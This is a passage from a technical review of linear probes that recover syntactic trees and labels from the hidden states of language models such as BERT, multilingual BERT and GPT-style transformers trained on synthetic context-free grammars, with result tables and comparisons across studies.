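Every tree has such an embedding, so finding one for a single sentence would mean little. The important claim is that one fixed $B$ works across sentences, including sentences it wasn't fitted to. This requires the network to arrange the word vectors of each new sentence in a way that reflects the sentence's tree.

The number of rows in $B$ limits its rank, the number of independent directions it can keep. For BERT-large, a square $B$ has about a million entries, while a $B$ with 64 rows has 65,536. Hewitt and Manning found that accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 rows for all three models they tested, whose hidden states have 768 or 1,024 numbers.

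The low rank strengthens the result in two ways. A smaller matrix has less capacity to learn English grammar from the annotated trees by itself. The low rank also suggests that the information about tree distances occupies a small part of the vector space, leaving most of it for other things. Sixty-four directions are enough to embed any one tree of up to 65 words exactly, so the limit is not severe for ordinary sentences. The task is still difficult because all sentences have to share the same 64 directions.

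Coenen and colleagues point out that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore get an approximate embedding by placing each word a random unit step away from the word it depends on. It wouldn't need any information about the rest of the tree, including which directions had already been used. This shows that the geometry is easy to produce, but not that BERT produces it this way.

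### Depth and direction

Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to find which of two linked words depends on the other, because distances don't determine this. The probe has its own matrix, trained so that the squared length of $Bh_i$ matches the word's depth, the number of links between it and the root of the tree. The shallowest word is the root, and in each linked pair the deeper word is the dependent.

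In the example, the root "bark" has depth 0, "dogs" has depth 1 and "gate" has depth 2. If we move the origin of the grid to "bark", "dogs" is at (−1,0) and "gate" is at (−1,1), with squared lengths of 1 and 2. A perfect embedding centred on the root would therefore give both distance and depth, but the two probes are fitted separately and don't have to agree.

### Scores for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning tested both probes on the *Wall Street Journal* treebank. The table gives the distance probe's UUAS and the share of sentences for which the depth probe found the right root.

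| Vectors | UUAS (%) | Correct root (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's input vectors, without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Weighted average of those input vectors | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Untrained LSTM on those input vectors | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1 |

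The weighted average represents each word as a blend of all the words in the sentence, with weights that halve with each word of distance. It does only slightly better than the chain.

The untrained LSTM is the most useful comparison for ELMo because it has the same input and hidden-state size. Training adds 17 points. The trees from the untrained network were mostly chains with a few simple changes, so vectors that record the neighbouring words are evidently not enough for the probe to learn to parse. Roots are easier to find without syntax. The probe finds more than half of them from context-free vectors, presumably because the root is usually a verb.

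A UUAS of 82.5% means that about 20 of the 24 links in a 25-word sentence are correct. If mistakes were independent, only about one such sentence in a hundred would have a perfect tree. They aren't independent, so the true share may well be higher, but perfect trees for long sentences are probably still uncommon.

The fitted distances also only approximate tree distances. Coenen and colleagues applied the probe to BERT-large and found that the average squared distance between linked words ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation. In an exact embedding, it would always be 1. The spanning tree can still be right, because it depends only on which pairs are closer than others.

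### One subspace for several languages

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, applied the distance probe to a version of BERT trained on text in 104 languages. They tested 11 of those languages, using Universal Dependencies trees. Average UUAS was 76.8%, compared with 47.9% for chains and 52.9% for a version of the network with random weights in its attention layers. Chinese had the lowest score, 66.3%, and Czech the highest, 83.7%. As in the English models, accuracy stopped improving once the probe's rank reached about 64 or 128.

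They then tested whether the languages share a subspace, by training a probe on some languages and using it on another.

| Training data for the probe | Average UUAS (%) |
|---|---|
| The test language | 76.8 |
| All 11 languages together | 74.1 |
| The ten other languages | 70.4 |
| The best single other language | 68.5 |

A probe trained without any trees from the test language still does far better than the baselines, so the network must arrange words in partly the same way across languages. But the overlap is uneven. For Chinese, the probe trained on the ten other languages scored 51.3%, only 7 points above the chain baseline.

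Word order explains less of the overlap than expected. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it. Chi and colleagues trained some probes on languages that nearly always put adjectives before the noun and others on languages that nearly always put them after, then tested both groups on French adjectives in each position. Both groups did about 2 points better on adjectives that follow the noun. If the probes had relied on the order they were trained on, each group would have done better on adjectives in that order.

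The subspace also seems to encode the type of each link. For every linked pair, Chi and colleagues took the difference between the two transformed vectors, $B(h_{\text{head}}-h_{\text{dependent}})$, and plotted these differences in two dimensions. Although the probe was never given relation labels, the differences formed clusters that largely matched the relations in Universal Dependencies, such as subject and adjectival modifier. English and French examples of the same relation were close together.

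*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) cites this as a possible explanation of the squared-distance formula, with each relation having its own difference vector. It can't be the full explanation, because if every adjective lay in exactly the same direction from its noun, the two adjectives in "big brown dogs" would be at the same point, although they are two links apart. Links of the same type must also vary somewhat in direction.

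### Adding arrows and labels

The links in a full dependency parse have directions and labels. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) combined Hewitt and Manning's two probes to get the directions. The distance probe scores the possible links, the depth probe rules out those that would make a shallower word depend on a deeper one, and an algorithm finds the best directed tree using the remaining links.

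Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, found a simpler way to get both directions and labels. Their probe, DepProbe, replaces the depth probe with a linear classifier that predicts each word's relation to the word it depends on. "Root" is one of the 37 options. DepProbe builds the tree in four steps.

1. Make the word with the highest probability of "root" the root.
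2. Find the word outside the tree that is closest to any word already in it, and link the two.
3. Point the link away from the root and label it with the new word's most probable relation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every word is in the tree.

With the grid from the example, the tree starts at "bark", adds "dogs" at distance 1, and then adds "gate", which is at distance 1 from "dogs" and 2 from "bark". Choosing the root determines the direction of every link.

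Both parts of DepProbe are linear, and together they have about 127,000 weights. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested it on treebanks for 13 languages, again with multilingual BERT. On average, it gave 67% of words the right head, and 60% both the right head and the right label. A standard parser scored 91% and 88%. Unlike UUAS, these scores count punctuation and the direction of links, so they are lower than they would be under Hewitt and Manning's rules.

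Training the parser adjusted 183 million weights, including BERT's own, while the probe had to use BERT's hidden states as they were. The gap between the probe and the parser therefore doesn't measure what the hidden states lack.

### A parser with the same matrix

A fairer comparison keeps the network frozen and gives the parser no more weights than the probe. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, did this by keeping the matrix $B$ and the distance formula and changing only the training objective. Their parser minimises the difference between the total length of the correct tree $T$ and that of the shortest tree:

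$$\sum_{(i,j)\in T} d_B(w_i,w_j)\;-\;\min_{T'}\sum_{(i,j)\in T'} d_B(w_i,w_j)$$

Suppose the current $B$ gives a distance of 1 for dogs–gate, 2 for gate–bark and 3 for dogs–bark. The correct tree links dogs–gate and dogs–bark, so its length is 1 + 3 = 4. The shortest tree links dogs–gate and gate–bark, so its length is 1 + 2 = 3, and the loss is the difference, 1. Training changes $B$ until the correct tree is the shortest and the loss is zero. For example, the loss would be zero if both correct links had length 1 and gate–bark had length 1.1. The structural probe's loss would still penalise the gate–bark distance, because it should be 2.

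On the last layer of multilingual BERT, the parser had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. The structural probe scored higher in all nine on Hewitt and Manning's second measure, the correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words. Each method did better on the measure closest to its training objective. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues recalculated the distances by counting links in the predicted trees, the difference in correlation nearly disappeared.

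They conclude that a probe needs no special design beyond being simple, and they tentatively recommend UUAS as the better-understood measure. One of their reviewers objected that the parser's objective requires the answer to be a tree, so the parser can't show whether the network organised its vectors as a tree by itself. They replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, only converted into distances.

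The structural probe and the parser both train only a linear map, so the probe's lower UUAS can underestimate how many links such a map can recover. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the tree is missing. A high distance correlation, however, supports a stronger claim than the parser does, namely that the vectors reflect how far apart any two words are in the tree, whether or not they are linked. The parser's 11-point lead may not carry over to other layers, because Hall Maudslay and colleagues used only the last layer, whereas Chi and colleagues got their best trees from the seventh and eighth of the network's twelve.

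### Which links the probe misses

An average score can hide a bias towards easy links. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, looked for such biases in BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They used ordinary English text to train the structural probe and the Polar Probe, an extended version that also predicts the direction and type of each link.

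The probe's accuracy fell as linked words got further apart and as the link got deeper in the tree. For the deepest links, the probe was about as accurate as using raw distances between hidden states without a trained map. The predictability of the words made little difference, which suggests that the probe doesn't depend on familiar word combinations. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tests this more directly with nonsense words.

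Ordinary text mixes these factors, so Diego-Simón and colleagues also generated 80,000 sentences from templates. Some put adverbs between the subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". At a distance of three words, accuracy on the subject–verb link had already fallen by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other sentences had nested clauses, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". The deepest pair, "fox" and "protects", is adjacent, while "mouse" and "moves" are nine words apart. The probe did better on the inner pairs, so distance mattered more than depth.

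The probe got more parses wrong than right when just one prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "The dogs near the gate bark". It tended to link the verb both to its subject and to the noun just before it, often losing the link between the preposition and its noun. It did worse when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, so "The dogs near the gates bark" should be harder than the first example. It also made more mistakes when the verb didn't agree with its subject.

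Earlier examples from Stanford NLP had looked more encouraging. They showed trees from BERT-large for four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a subject and its verb. The trees contained mistakes, but the subject and verb stayed close together in all of them. The two results are compatible because a verb can be close to both its subject and the wrong noun. Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that BERT-large, which reads in both directions, made this mistake somewhat less often than the left-to-right models.

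They offer three possible explanations for the probe's errors. Most links in its training data join adjacent words, which may bias $B$ towards short links. The networks may encode trees in a way that prevents any linear map from fully recovering them. Or the networks may themselves get the structure wrong. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the second would count directly against linear encoding.

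Vigneaux and colleagues used rank-64 probes on five language models and broke the scores down by grammatical relation. Peak UUAS ranged from 76.2% for ModernBERT to 81.5% for BERT-base. GPT-J, far larger at 6 billion parameters, scored 78.3%, so size alone doesn't make the recovered trees more accurate.

The links within set phrases, such as "up to", and between passive verbs and their auxiliaries, as in "were sold", were among the best recovered. Links between a main verb and the verb of an adverbial clause, such as "bark" and "pass" in "The dogs bark because strangers pass", were among the worst. Distance explains this difference much better than frequency, since adverbial clauses are about as common in the treebank as passive auxiliaries. Nine tenths of the passive auxiliaries are within two words of their verb, while the same share of adverbial clause links spans up to 17 words. In all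 five models, accuracy dropped steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off.

With distance held constant, the probe also did worse on relations in which many dissimilar words can be the head, the word that the other one depends on. A fully abstract representation of a relation would work equally well for any words, so Vigneaux and colleagues see this as a limit on how abstract the models' syntax is. Distance, its spread and the variety of heads account for 74% of the variation in the probe's performance between relations in BERT-base.

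As a control, they probed a model trained on sentences with shuffled words. Its UUAS never rose above 9.3%, about what random trees would score on sentences of 20 to 25 words. This is evidence that the probe can't produce trees from just any trained network. The score is strangely low, though, since Hewitt and Manning got 26.8% from word vectors with no context.

The distances can also reflect distinctions that the training trees don't contain. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* compares questions such as these:

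- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

The inner subject and verb ("him" and "eat", or "he" and "ate") are one link apart in all three types of question. But in all 13 models tested, the probe distance between them was longest in the second type and shortest in the third. The paper explains this with a theory from generative grammar in which certain clauses form tighter units than others. The differences from the first type are modest, roughly 5 to 20%, but they suggest that some of the mismatch between probe distances and link counts is systematic.

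### The missing test on translation encoders

Searches turned up no study that applies a structural probe to a dedicated translation encoder. Existing experiments on such encoders extracted trees from attention weights, used non-linear probes, or predicted only labels. The evidence that translation models encode syntax linearly is therefore limited to labels and the top-level outline of a sentence, and the claim is untested for complete trees.

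The network's design is unlikely to be an obstacle, since a linear map recovers 77% of the links from ELMo, which is a bidirectional LSTM like many translation encoders. It is less clear whether training on translation arranges the words in the same way. Translation encoders do about as well as language models on supertags, which is a reason for optimism. But in the upper layers of the translation encoder that Blevins and colleagues tested, even a non-linear probe detected links not much better than guessing.

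Attention weights don't settle the question either. Coenen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the weights from all of BERT-base's heads, and it detected links with 85.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The trees that Mareček and Rosa extracted from translation encoders were much less convincing, but their method wasn't trained on annotated trees. They suggest that a translation encoder may capture only the parts of a tree that help with translating, and that its syntax may differ from the trees linguists draw. A structural probe would probably give such an encoder a low score, because the probe's loss requires the right distance for every pair of words.

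A good test would fit $B$ separately to each layer of a translation encoder and compare the results with chains of neighbouring words, an untrained encoder of the same design, and a language model trained on the same sentences. It should use both the parser's objective and the structural probe's. If only the structural probe failed, the encoder could represent which words are linked but not how far apart the other pairs are in the tree.

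## What does a network trained on a context-free grammar encode?

When a linear probe gets part of an English tree wrong, it is hard to tell why. The hidden states may lack the structure, or the reference tree may follow a different convention or contain a parser's mistake. A good score may also partly reflect guesses based on the words alone. Strings from an artificial context-free grammar avoid most of these problems, because their true trees are known and any number of them can be generated.

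Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers on several such languages and then used a linear probe to look for the trees in their hidden states. Most of these networks were left-to-right language models, not translation encoders. But like translation networks, they were trained only on strings, without trees.

### Seven levels of rules

The main grammars, called the cfg3 family, have seven levels. Level 1 contains only the root, and each of the other levels has three symbols. The bottom level consists of 1, 2 and 3, the only symbols that appear in a finished string. Every rule rewrites a symbol as two or three symbols from the next level down. The generator starts at the root and picks among each symbol's rules with equal probability. Six rounds of rewriting produce a string of up to 729 symbols.

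The five hard grammars in the family differ mainly in the number of rules. The easiest, cfg3b, has two for each nonterminal, and the hardest, cfg3f, has three or four. The middle half of cfg3f's strings have between 191 and 302 symbols. These are the rules for its lowest nonterminals, 7, 8 and 9:

- 7 → 2 2 1, or 3 2 2, or 3 1 2, or 3 2
- 8 → 3 1 1, or 1 2, or 3 3 1
- 9 → 1 2 1, or 3 3, or 1 1

The strings are locally ambiguous. A 7 can produce "3 1 2", but as Allen-Zhu and Li point out, the same sequence also appears when a 9 and an 8 produce "3 3 1 2", or when an 8 and a 7 produce "3 3 1 2 2 1". A parser that immediately replaced every familiar group with its parent would soon make mistakes, so it has to keep several readings open until the rest of the string rules out all but one. The whole string almost always has only one possible tree.

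English is easier in this respect. In a grammar taken from the Penn Treebank, an adverb followed by an adjective always has an adjective phrase as its parent. Such patterns are rare in a grammar with only three symbols per level, because each symbol occurs in many rules. With so few symbols, a symbol's identity also reveals little about its place in the tree.

### Networks that saw only strings

The networks were the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers and 86 million weights. The original GPT-2 has a trained vector for each absolute position, such as the 40th. Allen-Zhu and Li also built two newer versions whose attention uses the distance between positions. One adds trained terms for each distance (relative attention), and the other rotates the query and key vectors so that their match depends on the distance between their positions (rotary positions).

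Allen-Zhu and Li trained each network for 100,000 steps to predict the next symbol, using about 4.9 billion symbols of freshly generated text. They then had it write a string from scratch or complete one from its first 50 symbols, and counted the string as correct only if the grammar could produce all of it. The versions with relative or rotary positions were nearly perfect even on the hardest grammars, while the original GPT-2 did noticeably worse on the two hardest, cfg3g and cfg3f.

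Memorisation can't explain this. The grammar cfg3f probably allows more than 10^80 strings, yet a random string of the same length would almost certainly break its rules. Allen-Zhu and Li also checked that the networks weren't reusing a small stock of patterns. They parsed 20,000 generated strings, compared their structures down to level 5, and found about as few duplicates as in strings from the grammar itself. Repeated draws from a pool of $N$ items usually produce the first duplicate after roughly $\sqrt{N}$ draws, so the number of structures the network can produce must be on the order of 20,000², or 400 million, which is more than its number of weights.

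### When a label becomes available

Generating valid strings doesn't yet show that the hidden states contain a tree. A toy grammar helps to explain what a left-to-right network could store and at which positions:

- root → A B, or B A
- A → 1 2
- B → 1 1

It produces only two strings, "1 2 1 1" and "1 1 1 2". This is the first one with its structure:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
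| Symbol | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent label | A | A | B | B |
| Last symbol of an A or B? | no | yes | no | yes |

The second row gives the ancestor labels one level up. The last row marks the phrase boundaries, the positions where an A or a B ends. A larger grammar has one such pair of rows for each level. A probe that gets all of them right has recovered the complete tree. The boundaries are necessary because two neighbouring phrases can have the same label, and the labels alone would not show where the first one ends.

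Both strings start with 1, so a left-to-right network has the same hidden state at position 1 in both. No probe that reads only this state can predict the first symbol's parent with more than 50% accuracy. The second symbol determines the first symbol's parent, so the network can encode the label A from position 2 on. This label helps predict later symbols, since the next symbol must be 1 after "1 2 1" and 2 after "1 1 1".

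In cfg3f, the end of a phrase can also be uncertain. After "3 2", a 7 may be complete, or it may need one more 2. If the next symbol is 2, that symbol could complete "3 2 2" or start a new 7 of the form "2 2 1". The network then needs at least one more symbol to determine whether it has passed a boundary.

### A linear probe over the whole string

Since the label of an early symbol may become available only much later, Allen-Zhu and Li built a probe that can use the hidden states at every position. Its scores for position $i$ are

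$$G_i(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{16}\sum_{k} w_{r,i\to k}\,f_r(h_k)$$

Here $h_k$ is the last layer's hidden state at position $k$. Each $f_r$ is a linear function that turns a hidden state into one score for every nonterminal, and there are 16 such functions. The weight $w_{r,i\to k}$ sets how much position $k$ counts when the probe labels position $i$. It comes from trained vectors $P$ that belong to the positions:

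$$w_{r,i\to k}=\frac{\exp(P_{i,r}\cdot P_{k,r})}{\sum_{k'}\exp(P_{i,r}\cdot P_{k',r})}$$

The formula resembles attention, but the probe's weights depend only on $i$ and $k$, while a transformer's attention weights change with the content of the string. After training, the probe's weights are the same for every string, so $G_i$ is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden states. The probe is therefore linear and can't multiply two hidden states together, as the structural probe does, or check whether the states at two positions match.

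This probe is still more powerful than a linear probe on a single hidden state, because it can add up weak clues from anywhere in a window of 512 positions, which contains 393,216 numbers. A high score therefore means that the labels are a linear function of all the states together, not that the state at each symbol contains that symbol's labels.

In the toy grammar, such a probe would succeed on the input symbols alone, without any network. To label position 1, it would put all its weight on position 2 and predict A if the symbol there is 2. This works because phrases in the toy grammar always end at the same positions. In cfg3f, the positions vary from string to string, so a probe with fixed weights can't locate them as easily. Some labels may still be predictable this way, so the probe's scores need to be compared with its scores on an untrained network.

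### How much of the tree the probe finds

The table shows the probe's accuracy in per cent on the ancestor labels of cfg3f, from the parent of each symbol up to the label just below the root. The last row is for a transformer with relative attention and random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a DeBERTa of the same size on the same grammars. DeBERTa is a variant of BERT that reads in both directions and learns to fill in masked symbols.

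| Network | 1 level up | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, absolute positions | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT, relative attention | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT, rotary positions | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

At every level, the probe makes at most one fifth as many errors on the rotary network's states as on the untrained network's. Training on next-symbol prediction evidently made most of the tree's labels recoverable by a linear probe.

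The untrained network does better five levels up than three, probably because position alone predicts many of the labels near the root. The root of cfg3f has four rules, and in three of them the first symbol is 20. A probe that always predicts "20" near the beginning of a string is right about three quarters of the time, whatever the hidden states contain. The labels three levels up are much harder to guess, so the gain there, from 44.6% to 95.2%, is the most convincing in the table.

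Labels are also harder to guess in a second kind of grammar, which has many more symbols. In one, cfg3e1, the label two levels up has 81 possible values, so a probe couldn't get every label right by luck. The probe got 27.6% right on the untrained network and 100% on the rotary one. Grammars like this are easier for a network to learn, though, because more symbols mean less ambiguity.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a version of the same probe to find phrase boundaries. On cfg3f, its accuracy on the rotary network was 100, 98.8, 99.1, 99.5 and 99.8%, from the lowest level to the highest. These figures need more caution because a typical string has only two or three phrases at the highest level, so a probe that always predicts "no boundary" is right about 99% of the time there. The probe scored 99.4% on the untrained network at this level, which leaves little room for improvement. Two levels up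 from the symbols, where boundaries are more common, it scored 85.6% on the untrained network, and training the network removed more than 90% of the errors.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude in the version published in 2025 that the hidden states linearly encode the parse structure. This is a fair description for single labels and boundaries, which the study scored one by one. Complete trees are a stricter test. With 98.8% accuracy, a string of 247 symbols would have about three wrong boundaries at that level alone. A tree built from the probe's answers would therefore usually contain some mistakes, though it would be far better than any linear probe has managed on English.

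### Reading in both directions

DeBERTa does slightly better than the GPT networks up to three levels above the symbols, but falls behind higher up. At the top, it is less than 9 points above the untrained network. This is surprising, because a network that reads the whole string should have an advantage in parsing it.

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to the training task. A network can usually restore a missing symbol from the 20 or so symbols around it, without identifying the large phrases. A network that generates strings from left to right has to identify them, because what follows a large phrase depends on which phrase it was. The GPT with relative attention uses DeBERTa's attention mechanism, so the comparison between these two is fairly direct. But they differ in reading direction as well as training task, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

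The claim that such networks struggle with deep structure also holds only for the harder grammars. On cfg3h, in the middle of the family, the probe got at least 99.7% of the labels right at every level for DeBERTa. For the rotary GPT, it scored lower on four of the five levels, with a minimum of 98.2%.

The probe may cause some of the GPT networks' errors. A left-to-right network can encode the label for an early symbol in a phrase only at later positions, and the probe's fixed weights can't adjust to where the phrase ends, which varies from string to string. DeBERTa can store the label at the symbol itself. If so, the middle columns of the table underestimate what the GPT networks encode.

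Allen-Zhu and Li also trained two simplified GPT networks. In one, attention depended only on the distance between positions. In the other, attention wasn't trained, and each of the eight heads averaged over a fixed number of preceding positions, from 1 to 255. The two networks' probe scores on cfg3f were about the same as the rotary network's, at 93.9% and 93.5% for the highest labels, but neither generated valid strings as well as the network with full relative attention. A linear probe can therefore find the labels equally well in two networks that differ in how well they use the grammar. Small differences between rows mean little, since each network was trained only once.

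### Labels at the ends of phrases

The full probe shows that the labels are somewhere in the string's hidden states. To find out where, Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the test with almost all of the probe's weights set to zero. One version used only the hidden state at position $i$, and the other also used the states at $i-1$ and $i+1$.

They evaluated these narrow probes at phrase boundaries. In the toy string "1 2 1 1", they tested the probes' predictions of the parent label at positions 2 and 4, where the network has read the whole phrase, but not at positions 1 and 3. For the GPT networks, the probes were accurate at every level of the tree. The state at or right next to the last symbol of a phrase contains the phrase's label, even when the phrase began a hundred symbols earlier.

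This is a stronger result than the full probe's high scores. The narrowest probe applies a linear function to a single hidden state, much like the linear probes on translation encoders, so it can't combine information from across the string to work out the label. The network has already combined that information and stored the label at one position. DeBERTa didn't store the higher labels at the boundaries in this way.

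The experimenter helps the probe in this test by picking out the phrase boundaries beforehand. A label at the end of a phrase would be of little use if nothing marked that position as an end. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore also tested whether the narrow probes could detect the boundaries themselves, and again a single state or its immediate neighbours were enough for good accuracy. The state at $i+1$ helps because, in cases like "3 2", the next symbol can reveal whether the phrase is over. The next symbol doesn't always settle this, but most boundaries become clear early.

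The end of a phrase is a sensible place to store its label. It is the first position where a left-to-right network has the necessary information, and the network needs the label right away to predict what follows. Attention also tends to go from the end of one phrase to the end of a neighbouring one.

This can't be tested as cleanly in English. The probes on translation encoders predicted ancestor labels at the start of phrases as well as at the end. A left-to-right encoder like Chang and Rafferty's has not yet read the whole phrase at its start, so low accuracy there is little evidence about whether the encoder represents the phrase once it is complete.

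### From small phrases to large ones

Allen-Zhu and Li also applied the probe to each of the 12 layers. It recovered labels and boundaries near the bottom of the tree from early layers, but those near the root only from later ones. Blevins and colleagues had found the same order in a translation encoder, where prediction of the great-grandparent label kept improving up to the last layer. In English, higher labels might need more layers because they are rarer or because annotators apply them less consistently. Neither explanation applies to the artificial grammar, which makes its pattern easier to interpret.

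The labels appear in a similar order during training. This table gives the full probe's accuracy for the GPT with absolute positions, which learned most slowly.

| Training steps | 1 level up | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 99.5 | 84.2 | 57.2 | 59.9 | 68.7 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 96.1 | 83.4 | 66.1 | 70.3 |
| 25,000 | 100 | 97.2 | 90.6 | 76.3 | 74.4 |
| 50,000 | 100 | 97.5 | 93.3 | 84.4 | 80.5 |

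After 2,500 steps, the parent labels could be recovered almost perfectly, but labels at the two highest levels could be recovered no better than from the untrained network. The GPT with relative attention went through the same stages much faster. After 2,500 steps, 86.8% of its labels three levels up could be recovered, and after 25,000 steps, so could over 91% of those at the two highest levels.

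The network learns the levels with some overlap. Between 10,000 and 50,000 steps, accuracy three levels up rose by ten points while the higher levels were also improving. Allen-Zhu and Li think learning the upper levels helps correct the lower ones, and they warn against concluding that one could train the layers separately.

*Unraveling Syntax*, a 2026 study of small transformers, finds that networks tend to learn a grammar's subgrammars (smaller grammars contained in the full one) in parallel instead of mastering the simpler ones first. This appears to contradict the bottom-up order, but the two findings may be compatible. *Unraveling Syntax* tracks prediction errors, and a network can get better at predicting symbols in every part of a grammar while its hidden states still contain only the small phrases. In the table above, too, several levels improve at the same time. An experiment by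 Garnier-Brun and colleagues supports the bottom-up order. According to *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), their networks learned correlations over short distances first, then over increasingly long ones.

### Later tests with other grammars

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) checks the boundary result most directly. The grammar has three levels of rules and eight symbols per level. Each nonterminal has two rules of two symbols and 16 rules of three symbols, all drawn at random. The strings are 8 to 27 symbols long, and a GPT-2-style transformer with 6 or 12 layers learns to predict only the last symbol.

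Parley's probe was a linear classifier on a single hidden state, at the position where the phrase ends. It was tested on strings of 27 symbols, in which every rule applied produces three symbols. Only about one in 8,000 training strings is of this kind, so the network had seen very few with this tree.

The prediction error fell in steps, with long plateaus between them. On the first plateau, the network used only the last few symbols. The error dropped once the probe could recover the label of the three-symbol phrase just before the final one. The probe could then recover the label of an earlier small phrase, and later that of the nine-symbol phrase at the start of the string, each in time for the next drop. Each label became recoverable when the network began to predict as well as that label allows. This is a closer link between representation and performance than Allen-Zhu and Li had shown,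 although a match in timing doesn't prove that the network uses the labels.

The two studies differ on where the highest labels appear. Parley could read them by the middle layer in both the 6-layer and 12-layer networks, and the second half of each network refined the prediction. In Allen-Zhu and Li's networks, the highest labels could be read only from the deeper layers. This is probably because their grammars have six levels of rules, which take more steps to work through than the three in Parley's.

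*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) examines what the hidden states encode at each position in a transformer trained on strings that all have the same tree. Neighbouring symbols form pairs, pairs form groups of four, and so on. In the first layer, the odd positions encode mainly the current symbol, and the even positions encode the parent of the pair they complete. The second layer adds the label of each group of four at the position where the group ends. The label of a pair remains for one more position and then disappears. The labels again appear at the ends of phrases, but because the tree is fixed, these are always at the same positions and the network does not have to find them. The experiments of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Parley are harder tests in this respect.

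All these networks are transformers. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, instead trained convolutional networks to identify the root symbol of a string. They studied how a network can learn to parse such a grammar and how much data it needs, which the earlier probing studies had left open. A later part of Allen-Zhu's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), compares network designs on two longer successors of cfg3f, with strings of up to 1,000 symbols. It scores the designs on the strings they generate, which measures how well each one learns the grammar but not whether it stores labels linearly at the ends of phrases, as GPT does.

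*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for certain layered grammars, one can build a transformer that predicts valid next symbols and keeps the nonterminals of each level in a linear subspace of its hidden states. This transformer's attention depends only on position, which fits the good probe scores of Allen-Zhu and Li's stripped-down networks.

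The proof shows that a linear encoding is possible, but not that training leads to one. It also requires all the rules for a nonterminal to have the same length, which cfg3f's don't. The number of neurons it needs grows with the number of different tree shapes. Parley counts 1,872 shapes for a grammar with three levels of rules in which every symbol can split into two or three. The same calculation for six levels gives more than 10^88 shapes, so a trained network of 86 million weights can't be encoding trees this way.

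### How the grammars differ from a natural language

The cfg3 grammars are more regular than any natural language. All the symbols of a string are at the same depth, and no symbol appears on two levels. A phrase therefore can't contain another phrase of its own type, whereas English noun phrases often contain other noun phrases. A network trained on cfg3f can use a separate set of labels for each of five levels, but one trained on English would have to represent the same label at any depth. The experiments don't show whether a linear probe could separate several nested noun phrases that end at the same word.

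Allen-Zhu and Li also chose the grammars so that each string has a single canonical tree. They made two other families, cfg8 and cfg0, in which some rules rewrite a symbol as just one other symbol. This puts the leaves at different depths but also gives many strings several valid trees. The networks learned to generate these languages well, but Allen-Zhu and Li couldn't run the test because there was no single correct label for the probe to predict.

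For a fourth family, cfg9, they allowed only one such rule-bearing symbol per level, used four symbols per level, and discarded any grammar that produced sample strings with more than one tree. Both the full and the narrow probes also worked on this family. The result thus extends to uneven trees, but not to ambiguous strings. Many English sentences have two trees, such as Parley's example, "I saw him with the binoculars". Nobody can say in advance which label a probe should find at the end of that sentence, or whether the hidden state should contain both.

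Words are probably a smaller obstacle. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each of the three bottom symbols with a word drawn at random from its own list, as an English grammar might replace "noun" with "dog" or "gate". With 90 or 300 words in total and no overlap between the lists, at least 98.9% of the strings from the network with relative attention were valid. The network gave similar input vectors to words from the same list, which in effect restored the three symbols before the first layer. When some words appeared in more than one list, as "bark" would in English, the share of valid strings fell as low as 91.9% with the smaller vocabulary but stayed at 100% with the larger one.

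They also trained networks on a grammar derived from the Penn Treebank, with parts of speech in place of words. Its strings average 28 symbols, and a network with only 135,000 weights produced valid ones about 95% of the time. Networks that small couldn't learn cfg3f. By this measure, the English grammar is much easier, and a network can presumably get most of it right without tracking large phrases. The near-perfect labels in cfg3f may be partly due to its difficulty, since the training task forces the network to learn structure that a network trained on English, or on translating it, often doesn't need.

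## How could such a network compute the parse?

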